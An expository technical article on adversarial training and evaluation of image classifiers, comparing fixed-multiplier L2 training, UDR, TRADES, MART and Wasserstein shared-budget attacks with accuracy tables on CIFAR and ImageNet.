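Azizmalayeri and Rohban prefer the L2 norm to LPIPS because L2 treats all pixels alike. They argue that LPIPS pushes perturbations into the background, where changes have less effect on the network's internal layers. On CIFAR-10, they found that the average change to an object's pixels was 1.42 times the change to the background with LPIPS and 1.69 times with L2. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ratios were 1.06 and 1.16. These results confirm that LPIPS attacks place relatively more of the perturbation in the background than L2 attacks do, but not that this difference affects robustness.

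### Why confident images move further

On CIFAR-10 test images, PGD produced perturbations of nearly constant L2 norm. The penalised attack's perturbations grew with the probability the network assigned to the correct class, and were close to zero for images it confidently misclassified.

Both the unsquared norm and the margin loss contribute to this. Suppose the loss is linear near x with gradient norm g, and the correct class leads by m. Moving a distance s raises the margin loss from −m to −m + gs. Under WRM's squared penalty, the best distance is still g/(2γ), regardless of m. Under an unsquared penalty λs, each unit of distance raises the loss by g and the penalty by λ. The attacker stays at x if g is below λ, and otherwise moves until the loss stops rising. With λ = 0.5, the image with gradient norm 0.4 from the earlier example would not move, while the one with norm 2 would move until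 the loss flattened.

Carlini and Wagner's loss is designed to flatten. If it stops rising once a wrong class leads by κ, an attacker with g above λ moves a distance of (m + κ)/g. A confidently correct image has a large m, so it receives a large perturbation. For an image that the network already gets wrong by more than κ, moving does not increase the loss, and the penalty shrinks the initial noise towards zero. Azizmalayeri and Rohban do not derive the pattern or state a value for κ, but a capped loss would produce what they plotted.

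The result is smaller perturbations for images near a boundary, which is close to what Balaji and colleagues wanted. However, WRM's guarantee of a single peak no longer holds with the unsquared norm. The norm grows linearly along any straight line out from x, so it adds no curvature in that direction, however large λ is.

### The envelope argument

Azizmalayeri and Rohban also give a reason why a fixed multiplier λ should help against unforeseen attacks. Let L(ε) be the highest loss within an L2 ball of radius ε around an image, and let r₀ be the size of the perturbation that the penalised attacker chooses. The envelope theorem describes how the best achievable value changes as a constraint loosens, and it implies that the slope of L at r₀ is λ.

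Now suppose an unforeseen attack changes the image by an L2 distance r. Its result lies in the L2 ball of radius r, so its loss is at most L(r). If r is close to r₀,

L(r) ≈ L(r₀) + λ(r − r₀)

Training reduces L(r₀), and the fixed λ limits how fast the loss can rise beyond r₀. The unforeseen attack can therefore do only slightly more damage than the training attack if the two have similar L2 sizes.

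WRM's duality argument, applied to one image, gives the stronger result that the right-hand side is an upper bound on L(r) for every r, provided the training attack finds the true maximum of ℓ − λ‖δ‖₂. A difference in size then loosens the bound but does not make it false. Five gradient steps may miss the maximum, which is a more serious problem.

The sizes do differ a great deal. On the fixed-multiplier CIFAR-10 network, the training attack had an average L2 norm of 1.31, and every unseen attack was larger:

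| Unseen attack | What it changes | Average L2 norm | Accuracy, fixed multiplier | Accuracy, PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | the image's compressed encoding | 2.07 | 61.37% | 48.16% |
| ReColorAdv | colours | 2.18 | 69.14% | 66.45% |
| StAdv | positions of pixels | 3.67 | 41.57% | 45.31% |
| Gaussian blur | sharpness | 5.68 | 62.36% | 55.89% |
| Elastic | shape, by warping | 7.87 | 36.83% | 34.02% |
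| PGD₀ | a few pixels, by any amount | 7.87 | 63.37% | 57.22% |
| Gaussian noise | all pixels, at random | 12.39 | 52.93% | 39.06% |

Azizmalayeri and Rohban estimated the average slope of the loss for this network as 0.38. With that as λ, the bound allows the loss to exceed its training level by 0.29 for JPEG, 0.90 for StAdv and 4.2 for noise. A network that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, so the bound for noise is too loose to be of practical use. Yet the network's largest gain over PAT, almost 14 points, was against noise. Its gain against JPEG, the attack closest in size to the training attack, was 13 points. Similarity in L2 size therefore does not explain where the method helps.

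The measured slopes partly support the theory. The fixed-multiplier network had the lowest slope of the seven networks measured and the highest average accuracy on unseen attacks. Training in an L-infinity ball gave the next lowest slope, 0.63, but lower accuracy on unseen attacks than PAT or L2 training, whose slopes were 0.76 and 0.86. MMA, which trains at the decision boundary, had the highest slope, 1.65, but still did better on unseen attacks than L-infinity training.

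### Results at matched clean accuracy

For the main comparison, Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and adjusted the training attacks to bring clean accuracy close to 80%. For the fixed-ball networks, this meant training radii of 1.3 in L2 and 10/255 in L-infinity. The norm-bounded tests used 40-step PGD with radii of 1.0 and 8/255.

| Training | Clean | L2 attack | L-infinity attack | Mean over unseen attacks |
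|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 80.43% | 54.17% | 48.12% | 55.37% |
| PAT | 80.31% | 46.19% | 43.19% | 49.44% |
| L2 ball | 78.59% | 51.48% | 45.60% | 47.72% |
| L2 ball, stepwise radii | 78.08% | 50.38% | 43.64% | 48.56% |
| L-infinity ball | 79.98% | 38.45% | 53.41% | 40.84% |
| L-infinity ball, stepwise radii | 80.90% | 37.69% | 51.45% | 44.52% |

The fixed multiplier beat L2 training on both L2 and unseen attacks. Against L-infinity attacks it scored 5.3 points below L-infinity training, so it did not improve the score that most papers on CIFAR-10 report. IAAT, Balaji and colleagues' method that gives each example its own radius, averaged 42.43% on unseen attacks. DDN, another method that trains at the decision boundary, averaged 36.10%, with a clean accuracy of only 72.18%.

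The ablation with stepwise radii tests whether the gain comes from varying the size of the perturbation. The attacker could use the full radius when the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5. The radius dropped to 55% of its full value below 0.5, 30% below 0.25 and 3% below 0.1. This raised the unseen mean by 3.7 points for L-infinity training but by only 0.8 for L2 training. The fixed multiplier beat L2 training by 7.7 points, so varying the size seems to account for little of that gap. The two methods also differ in their margin loss and step schedule, and the ablation does not separate the effects of these from the effect of the penalty.

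Part of the lead over PAT comes from Gaussian noise and blur, which do not search for a harmful perturbation. Without them, the lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 5.9 points to 4.2.

On ImageNet-100, with ResNet-34 networks at about 70% clean accuracy, the fixed multiplier averaged 40.51% accuracy on unseen attacks, compared with 37.35% for PAT, 34.22% for L-infinity training and 33.44% for L2 training. It beat PAT on all eight unseen attacks, but its largest gain was again on noise, and excluding noise and blur halves its average lead over PAT from 3.2 points to 1.6. As on CIFAR-10, it beat L2 training on L2 attacks (46.59% to 40.07%) and lost to L-infinity training on L-infinity attacks (46.47% to 50.35%). The journal version, *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization* (2023), reports the same average gains over earlier methods on both data sets.

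### AutoAttack and later benchmarks

Azizmalayeri and Rohban wrote that AutoAttack would not have changed their results, but they ran it only on their own networks and PAT's. On CIFAR-10, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered their fixed-multiplier network's accuracy from 54.17% to 44.98% under the L2 attack and from 48.12% to 38.47% under L-infinity. PAT's accuracy fell to 39.21% and 33.75%, so their network still led PAT. They did not test its lead over L2 training with AutoAttack. That lead was 2.7 points under PGD, smaller than the 9.2 points their network lost under the L2 attack.

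An outside comparison suggests caution about that lead. Laidlaw and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the same radii on a CIFAR-10 network trained in an L2 ball. Its accuracy was 47.8% under L2 attacks, 39.5% under L-infinity attacks and 85.0% on clean images, all higher than the fixed-multiplier network's. Their network was a larger ResNet-50, which may explain the difference, but showing that a penalty beats a fixed L2 ball on L2 attacks would require running AutoAttack on networks of the same architecture.

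Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, reserve the term "unforeseen" for attackers who can do everything the training attacker can and more. They object that PAT's training attack already covers much of the usual tests. Their method, variation regularisation, penalises the largest difference between the network's outputs for any two images in the training ball. Added to L-infinity training on CIFAR-10, it raised the share of images classified correctly under every attack in a mixed set from 2.48% to 12.59%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. Added to PAT, it raised accuracy against LPA from 9.8% to 30.8% with no loss of clean accuracy.

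Azizmalayeri and Rohban took several of their attacks from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019). Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later expanded their collection into an ImageNet benchmark with eight core attacks. L2 training averaged 13.9% accuracy on this benchmark and L-infinity training averaged 10.0%, which supports treating L2 as the stronger baseline. On a 100-class subset, PAT scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best fixed-ball training, and adding variation regularisation raised PAT's score to 29.5%. On the full benchmark, DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images, reached 27.7% without adversarial training.

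*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) used 18 attacks from the same collection and found a case where fixed-ball training made a network more vulnerable to new attacks. Perturbing the network's internal activations instead of the image gave better trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy.

Averages over attacks can also hide a complete failure against one of them. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and every network did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. The fixed-multiplier network has the same weakness. Its accuracy against LPA on CIFAR-10 was 1.50%, compared with 5.14% for PAT and 10% for random guessing.

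## UDR, which replaces the ball's hard edge with a cost

Unified distributional robustness (UDR) keeps the radius of the fixed ball but lets the attacker go past it. The penalty per unit of distance is low inside the ball and much higher outside, whereas the fixed-multiplier attack penalizes distance at the same rate everywhere. UDR also adjusts the multiplier during training. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) applies this penalty to PGD training, TRADES and MART, which all use a fixed ball.

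### TRADES and MART

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. It gets some images wrong before any attack. It gets others right, but they lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each part:

CE(x, y) + β · max over x′ in the ball of KL(x, x′)

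CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images, which is zero when the predictions match. The KL term doesn't use the label, so the attack searches for the image that changes the prediction most, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so the attack starts from a slightly noisy copy.

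The weight β sets the trade-off between the two terms. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

MART concentrates on images that the network already gets wrong. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, used an adversarially trained network to pick two groups of CIFAR-10 training images, each 13% of the set. The network had misclassified one group and correctly classified the other. When they retrained without perturbing the misclassified group, robust accuracy dropped sharply. Leaving the other group unperturbed made little difference. MART's loss is

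BCE(x′, y) + β · (1 − p) · KL(x, x′)

where p is the probability that the network gives the right class on the clean image. The factor 1 − p makes the disagreement term count most for misclassified images. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, adds a term to ordinary cross-entropy that grows with the probability of the likeliest wrong class. The attacked image x′ comes from the same PGD attack as in standard adversarial training.

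Bui and colleagues alter two of these losses to fit their framework. Their version of MART applies the boosted loss to the clean image, and the attacker maximises the disagreement. Their version of PGD training adds the ordinary loss on the clean image.

### The fixed ball as an infinite cost

WRM's attacker moves an image and leaves nothing to compare it with, so WRM cannot express the disagreement term in TRADES. Bui and colleagues solve this by writing each training example as (x, x, y), with two copies of the image. The attacker pays to move the first copy, and the cost of changing the second copy or the label is infinite. All three methods then have a loss of the form g(x′, x, y), and the duality theorem behind WRM gives the training problem

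min over θ and λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + the average of max over x′ of ( g(x′, x, y) − λ c(x′, x) ) ]

Here λ is the multiplier and ε limits the average cost.

Kim and Kwon represent a fixed ball with a cost that is zero inside the ball and infinite outside it, so the attacker stays inside at any positive λ. Minimizing the term λε then drives λ towards zero, which leaves the ordinary fixed-ball loss.

Bui and colleagues use a slightly different cost, which equals the distance inside the ball and infinity outside, but get the same result. Every image inside the ball has a cost of at most ε, so the average cost is also at most ε, and the limit on the average never restricts the attacker. For any positive λ, the expression in square brackets is at least the fixed-ball loss, because λ(ε − c) is never negative inside the ball. As λ shrinks to zero, the expression approaches that loss. *Wasserstein distributional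 robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also recovers TRADES, but does so by keeping an ordinary distance and setting the Wasserstein order p to infinity.

### A finite cost beyond the edge

An infinite cost gives gradient ascent nothing to follow. UDR replaces it with a cost that has a kink at the radius. For an image at distance d from the original,

ĉ = d if d < ε, and ε + (d − ε)/τ otherwise

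The cost rises with distance at a rate of 1 inside the ball and 1/τ outside. On CIFAR-10, the recommended τ is 4/255, so the outside rate is about 64 times the inside rate. As τ approaches zero, the outside rate grows without limit and the edge becomes that of the fixed ball. At τ = 1, the two rates are equal, so the cost is the distance.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Start each image at a random point in the ball.
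2. Push every pixel value by η in the direction that raises g, using only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does.
3. Pull the image back by ηλ times the gradient of the cost. Repeat steps 2 and 3 k times, with no projection, then clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1.
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← λ − η_λ(ε − average ĉ over the batch).
5. Update the weights θ on the attacked and clean images.

The push and pull are separate steps because the cost's gradient is far larger than the loss's, about 600 times larger on MNIST. In a combined step, the cost would pull the images back to where they started.

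On CIFAR-10, the pull uses half the squared L2 distance, because the gradient of the L-infinity distance affects only one pixel value at a time. With the squared distance, each value's perturbation shrinks by a fraction ηλ inside the ball and ηλ/τ outside.

With ε = 8/255, η = 2/255 and τ = 4/255, the pull removes a fraction λ/2 of any perturbation outside the radius, which is 20% when λ = 0.4. If a pixel value is perturbed by 7/255, a push takes the perturbation to 9/255, just outside the radius, and the pull reduces it to 7.2/255. PGD would have clipped it to 8/255. If the perturbation is exactly 8/255, a push takes it to 10/255 and the pull returns it to 8/255, so this λ holds it at the radius. With λ = 0.1, the pull removes only 5%, which takes 9/255 back to 8.55/255, and the next push and pull carry it past 10/255. Inside the ball, the pull removes only about 0.3% of the perturbation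 even at λ = 0.4.

The multiplier update still measures distance in L-infinity. An image whose largest change is 9/255 has a cost of 8/255 + 1/4, or about 0.28, nine times the target of 0.031. Its excess over the target cancels the slack from about eight images that the attack did not move. A few images beyond the edge can therefore raise λ for the whole batch, while a batch that stays well inside the ball lowers it.

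| Setting | Value on CIFAR-10 | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8/255 | where the cost steepens, and the target for its average |
| η and k | 2/255 and 10 | the size and number of the pushes |
| τ | 4/255 | how hard the edge is |
| λ | learned | how strongly the cost pulls images back |
| η_λ | very small | how quickly λ responds to each batch |
| β | 6 for TRADES, 5 for MART | the weight of the attacked term |

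### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The results below compare each method with its UDR version. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

| Network, data and radius | Method | Clean accuracy, original → UDR | AutoAttack, original → UDR |
|---|---|---|---|
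| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD training | 86.4% → 86.4% | 42.5% → 44.8% |
| | TRADES | 80.8% → 84.4% | 49.1% → 49.9% |
| | MART | 81.9% → 80.1% | 48.2% → 49.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 0.01 | PGD training | 72.4% → 73.5% | 39.3% → 41.9% |
| | TRADES | 68.1% → 69.6% | 46.7% → 47.8% |
| | MART | 68.1% → 67.5% | 44.8% → 48.5% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD training | 84.93% → 84.60% | 52.12% → 52.98% |
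| | TRADES | 85.70% → 84.93% | 53.82% → 54.45% |
| | AWP | 85.57% → 85.51% | 53.91% → 54.40% |

UDR raised AutoAttack accuracy in all nine pairs. The ResNet-18 figures are less reliable because Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images. The 0.8-point gain for TRADES on CIFAR-10 amounts to eight images, though clean accuracy also rose by 3.6 points. The WideResNet figures cover all 10,000 test images. The gains there were smaller, between 0.5 and 0.9 points, and clean accuracy fell slightly.

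The CIFAR-100 radius of 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255. At 8/255, Bui and colleagues tested CIFAR-100 only with PGD. UDR raised accuracy under PGD from 22.8% to 26.5% for PGD training, but only from 30.3% to 30.8% for TRADES and from 32.0% to 32.3% for MART. The gains for TRADES and MART are so small that they mean little under PGD alone, especially since *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES networks can look more robust than they are.

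The advantage lasted under attacks larger than the training radius. On CIFAR-10, under a PGD attack at 20/255, the UDR version of PGD training had 7.1% accuracy and the original had 3.6%. On MNIST, with a training radius of 0.3 and an attack radius of 0.375, the UDR version had 79.2% accuracy and the original had 6.8%. However, UDR can train on perturbations beyond 0.3, and the MNIST comparison doesn't include PGD training at a larger radius.

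UDR also did better against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed radius. On the WideResNet, the average gains over three settings of the attack were 5.3 points for PGD training, 4.9 for AWP and 1.9 for TRADES. The other tests gave every image the same perturbation limit. Bai and colleagues note that earlier work used distributional attackers to motivate training and then tested with ordinary attacks on each image. The same is true of UDR, so its results don't measure robustness to the distributional attacker in its theory.

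### The soft edge and the learned multiplier

By the end of training on CIFAR-10, UDR's perturbations had an average L-infinity norm of 0.034, compared with 0.031 for PGD. About 78% of the pixel changes exceeded the radius, though none by more than 10%. Part of UDR's gain could therefore come from training on slightly larger perturbations.

Bui and colleagues tested this by enlarging the ball in ordinary PGD training. A radius of 0.034 raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 46.0% to 46.7%, but a radius of 0.037 lowered it to 44.9%. UDR reached 48.9%, so the larger radius accounts for about 0.7 points of UDR's 2.9-point gain. They also tried a radius of 16/255 and radii that grew or shrank during training, but none matched UDR.

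The other 2.2 points come from the soft edge and the learned multiplier together. No experiment in the paper keeps the edge soft while holding λ fixed, so how much each contributes is unknown. The limited indirect evidence suggests that the soft edge contributes more. When τ was very small, which makes the edge nearly hard, UDR barely improved on PGD training even though it still learned λ. A very large τ was harmful, and at τ = 1 clean accuracy fell to 68.7%. These results don't isolate the effect of the edge, because changing τ also changes how fast λ moves.

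Bui and colleagues also report that λ fell to zero from every starting value and stayed there. If so, the multiplier had no effect late in training. But this is hard to reconcile with the measured perturbations, whose average size was above ε and should have raised λ. With λ at zero, no penalty pulls a pixel back towards the ball, and ten steps of 2/255 could take it far more than 10% beyond ε. Under the published update, a value pushed steadily outwards would settle at 0.034 if λ were about 0.37.

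WRM is the closest comparison to a fixed-multiplier control. Bui and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with several penalty weights. At 86.7% clean accuracy, WRM had 32.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.8% for UDR at 86.4% clean accuracy. The lowest penalty weights raised WRM's robust accuracy to 45.2% but lowered its clean accuracy to 71.6%. WRM also has no hard edge and penalises squared L2 distance, so the gap can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

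The UDR paper attributes the method's benefit partly to flexibility, and illustrates this with points in a plane. Points near the decision boundary moved further than the ball would have allowed, while distant ones stayed close to where they began. Under an attack with twice the training radius, UDR scored 82.6% and PGD training 74.5%. The CIFAR-10 results show less sign of this flexibility. UDR ignores the size of the gradient when it perturbs an image, so it pushes an image with a flat loss as hard as one with a steep loss. Most pixel changes ended up in a narrow band just outside the radius, which looks more like a slightly larger ball with a blurred edge than a separate radius for each image.

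### Later comparisons

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared UDR with PGD training at 8/255, using three random seeds for each. The paper studies robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training, usually just after the first learning-rate cut, and then declines. It therefore records both the best and the final accuracy under ten-step PGD.

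| Network and data | Training | Clean | Best, PGD | Final, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
| | UDR | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 57.42% | 29.37% | 21.87% |
| | UDR | 56.20% | 29.35% | 22.07% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.51% | 55.64% | 48.81% |
| | UDR | 85.99% | 55.82% | 49.01% |

At their best, UDR and PGD training were nearly equal. UDR's only clear lead was at the end of training on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, where its clean accuracy was about a point lower. The lead there was similar under AutoAttack, with 42.81% accuracy for UDR and 41.62% for PGD training, but it disappeared at a test radius of 4/255.

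These results also cast doubt on the original ResNet-18 comparison. The PGD baseline of Bui and colleagues scored 42.5% under AutoAttack after 200 epochs, close to the 41.62% that Liu and colleagues measured. If the PGD baseline had also overfitted, stopping its training earlier might have produced some of UDR's gain without changing the attack.

The 2023 paper *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* provides a second check by rerunning the UDR code for PGD training on CIFAR-10. The rerun got 81.7% clean accuracy and 48.4% under AutoAttack, where Bui and colleagues had reported 86.4% and 44.8%. Robustness was therefore 3.6 points higher and clean accuracy 4.7 points lower. Raising β in TRADES from 1 to 5 makes a similar trade, so a higher AutoAttack score for UDR is evidence of a better method only if clean accuracy does not fall.

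## One perturbation budget shared across the data set

WRM and UDR both start from a limit on the average size of the perturbations, but the attacks used to test them on images mostly gave every image the same limit. In 2023, Bai and colleagues built an attack that limits only the average, dividing one budget among all the test images. Networks that do well on the standard test lose much more accuracy under this attack, and a later version is even stronger.

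### Ten images and one budget

In the average-budget threat model, the attacker may alter the test set as long as the Wasserstein distance of order p between the original and altered sets is at most ε. If dᵢ is the distance that image i moves, the limit is

(average of dᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

As in WRM, the attacker cannot change labels. The attacker also cannot give hard images more weight, which some methods allow by adding a divergence to the budget.

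With ten images and p = 2, the mean squared distance is at most ε², so the squared distances can add up to at most 10ε². The attacker can move one image by √10 · ε, or about 3.16ε, if the other nine are unchanged, or two images by about 2.24ε each if the other eight are unchanged.

To see the effect on accuracy, suppose that ε is 8 brightness steps and that a network classifies all ten images correctly. Their margins, the distances to the nearest misclassified point, are 2, 4, 6, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 20 and 30 steps. A fixed-ball attacker fools the three images with margins below 8. With a shared budget at p = 2, the attacker has 10 × 64 = 640 squared steps to divide among the images. The attacker can fool the seven images with the smallest margins by moving each only as far as its margin, which uses 4 + 16 + 36 + 81 + 100 + 121 + 144 = 502 squared steps. The eighth would need 196, and only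 138 remain.

| Order p | Furthest one image can move alone | Images fooled | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (fixed ball) | 8 steps | 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 14.2 steps | 6 | 40% |
| 2 | 25.3 steps | 7 | 30% |
| 1 | 80 steps | 8 | 20% |

As before, p = ∞ gives the fixed ball. Lowering p never weakens the attacker, because any set of moves that meets the limit at one p also meets it at every smaller p.

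Every fooled image counts the same, so the attacker does best by fooling the images with the smallest margins first. The attack therefore fools every image whose margin is below some cutoff, which is 12 steps in the p = 2 row. A fixed-ball attack with a radius of 12 steps would leave the same accuracy, so a shared budget amounts to a larger fixed ball whose radius depends on how the network's margins are spread.

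### The first-order attack

Nobody knows the margins of a real network exactly, so Bai and colleagues worked from gradients. Let gᵢ be the size of the loss gradient at image i, measured in the dual norm, and let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. For a small budget, the best attack moves image i by

dᵢ = ε · (gᵢ/G)^(q−1), where G = (average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q)

and raises the average loss by about εG. At p = 2 the distance is proportional to the gradient. At p = ∞ the exponent is zero and every image moves by ε. As p approaches 1, the steepest images take almost everything. For the two images with gradient norms 2 and 0.4, a budget of ε = 0.18 at p = 2 gives moves of 0.25 and 0.05, the same as WRM's attacker makes with γ = 4.

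The multi-step version, W-PGD, repeats three operations:

1. Compute the loss gradient at every test image.
2. Move each image a small step in PGD's direction, scaled by (gᵢ/G)^(q−1).
3. If the whole set has moved too far, shrink all the perturbations by the same factor until the set is back within the budget.

Measuring the distance in step 3 exactly would require finding the matching between original and altered images that gives the smallest overall distance. Bai and colleagues avoid this computation by pairing each image with its own altered copy. The resulting distance is at least as large as the true one, so the attack stays within the budget. With p = ∞ and the L-infinity norm, W-PGD becomes ordinary PGD.

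The choice of loss matters more here than in a fixed-ball attack. Cross-entropy is steep at images that the network already gets wrong, so an attack that follows it spends budget on them for nothing. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), the scale-free loss in AutoAttack, also keeps rising after the label has flipped. Bai and colleagues therefore cut it off at the boundary. Their loss, ReDLR, is

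−(right class's logit − second-highest logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

when the network is right, and zero when it is wrong. An image stops attracting budget once the network misclassifies it.

W-PGD was tested on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack. Under W-PGD with p = 2 and the same ε, it was 61.32% with cross-entropy, 79.00% with DLR and 45.46% with ReDLR. With the two older losses, W-PGD was a weaker attack than AutoAttack despite having more freedom to perturb the data. At an L2 radius of 0.5, average accuracy was 75.78% under AutoAttack and 61.69% under W-PGD with ReDLR.

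### Estimating accuracy without running the attack

Any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. For a lower bound, Bai and colleagues used the estimate that the average loss can rise by only about εG. Let C be the average loss on correctly classified images and W the average loss on misclassified ones. Turning a right answer into a wrong one raises the loss by roughly W − C, so accuracy can fall by at most about

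εG / (W − C)

If W − C is 1 and εG is 0.05, the attack can lower accuracy by about five percentage points. For a large WideResNet-70-16, computing the upper and lower bounds took 1.46 seconds per 100 images, while AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds.

The lower bound holds only in the limit of small budgets, and it assumes that the attack rarely succeeds. A 2019 network by Yair Carmon and colleagues had 89.69% clean accuracy. Under a fixed-ball attack at 2/255, its accuracy was 84.6%, and the bounds were 83.5% and 85.1%. With p = 2 and a budget of only 1/255, the bounds widened to 75.5% and 87.6%, and the measured accuracy was 86.0%. At the standard radius of 8/255, even with a fixed ball, the lower bound for some networks was above the accuracy that AutoAttack measured, so the bound is a quick estimate and should not be used as a certificate at that radius.

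Bai and colleagues also extend the bounds to unseen images. The chance that this guarantee fails depends on the number of images multiplied by a small distance raised to the power of the input dimension, and it shrinks as that product grows. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, which makes the product tiny, so the guarantee is of no practical use there.

### Why common losses misdirect a shared budget

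*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the worst-case average loss is guaranteed to rank networks in the same order as robust accuracy only if the loss is a fixed positive amount for each error plus a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy, DLR and ReDLR do not meet this condition.

A network with higher robust accuracy can also have a higher cross-entropy loss. Suppose there are ten classes, all test images have the same label, and two networks each give a constant output. The first gives the right class a probability of 11% and each of the others slightly under 10%, so it is right on every image under any attack, with a loss of 2.2. The second gives the right class 49% and one wrong class 51%, so it is always wrong, yet its loss is only 0.71. Le and colleagues prove that such reversals exist for every p and every positive budget,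 for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy and DLR. They also found a pair of real pretrained CIFAR-10 networks in which the one with higher robust accuracy had the higher worst-case cross-entropy at every p they plotted.

The theorems concern the ranking of networks, but the same mismatch also weakens attacks. Under a shared budget, distance used on an image that never crosses the decision boundary is unavailable for other images, whereas a fixed-ball attack gives each image its own budget. ReDLR doesn't fix this, because it rises whenever the correct class's lead shrinks, whether or not the predicted label changes. Step 3 of W-PGD, which shrinks all the perturbations together, can also move a barely misclassified image back across the boundary.

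Le and colleagues therefore split the attack into two stages. Their Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) first uses a loss to search for misclassified points near each image. It then chooses among these points to cause the most errors within the budget, without using the loss. WDA can also divide an image's weight between its original and altered versions. In the ten-image example, the remaining 138 squared steps would be enough to put 70% of the eighth image's weight on its altered version, which lowers accuracy from 30% to 23%.

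### How far strong fixed-ball models fall

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 for networks by Bartoldson et al., Zekai Wang et al., Yuancheng Xu et al., Jiequan Cui et al., Vikash Sehwag et al., and Wong et al. The WDA columns use the search method that Le et al. designed for it.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, p = ∞ | W-PGD, p = 2 | WDA, p = 2 | WDA, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
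| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 58.72% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| Zekai Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 55.57% | 38.32% | 24.87% |
| Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16% | 67.73% | 50.96% | 35.17% | 22.12% |
| Xu, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69% | 63.89% | 52.38% | 40.76% | 27.69% |
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| Wong, PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% | 37.87% | 13.00% | 2.49% |

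At p = 2, these networks' accuracy is 23 to 33 points lower than under AutoAttack. Most of WDA's advantage over W-PGD comes from allocating the budget better. For Zekai Wang's network, reallocating the budget while keeping the W-PGD search lowered accuracy from 55.57% to 42.80%. Switching to WDA's search as well lowered it to 38.32%.

The ranking of the networks also changes. Xu's network is almost four points behind Cui's under AutoAttack but more than five ahead under WDA at p = 2, where it also beats Zekai Wang's much larger network. A fixed-ball score counts the images with margins above 8/255 but does not measure how far above they are.

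Smaller networks on harder data had almost no accuracy left. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues fell from 27.67% under AutoAttack to 4.09% under WDA at p = 2. On ImageNet at 4/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by Hadi Salman and colleagues fell from 25.66% at p = ∞ to 2.65% at p = 2.

WDA with its own search gave the lowest accuracy at p = 2 on all 18 networks that Le and colleagues tested. It is less suited to a fixed ball (p = ∞), where it left Bartoldson's network with 76.05% accuracy, more than AutoAttack did. All these figures are upper bounds, since a better search could find nearer misclassified points.

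The attack's strength depends heavily on how the budget is allocated. In an earlier version of the paper, the attack always left half of each image's weight in place and moved the other half by up to 16/255, which keeps the average distance within 8/255. Bartoldson's network kept 65.25% accuracy under this even split and 28.53% when WDA could choose the allocation at the same p = 1. On three CIFAR-100 networks, the even split was weaker than the same attack in an ordinary fixed ball.

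The 65.25% also implies an accuracy of about 36.8% on the copies moved by up to 16/255. WDA's 42.57% at p = 2 is much closer to this than to the 73.71% at 8/255. For this network, then, sharing a budget of 8/255 at p = 2 lowers accuracy about as much as a fixed ball with a radius somewhat below 16/255.

### Training against the shared budget

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) trained networks against the p = 2 attacker, using a loss that follows TRADES with β = 6. They wanted to set the budget itself because WRM's fixed multiplier does not control it.

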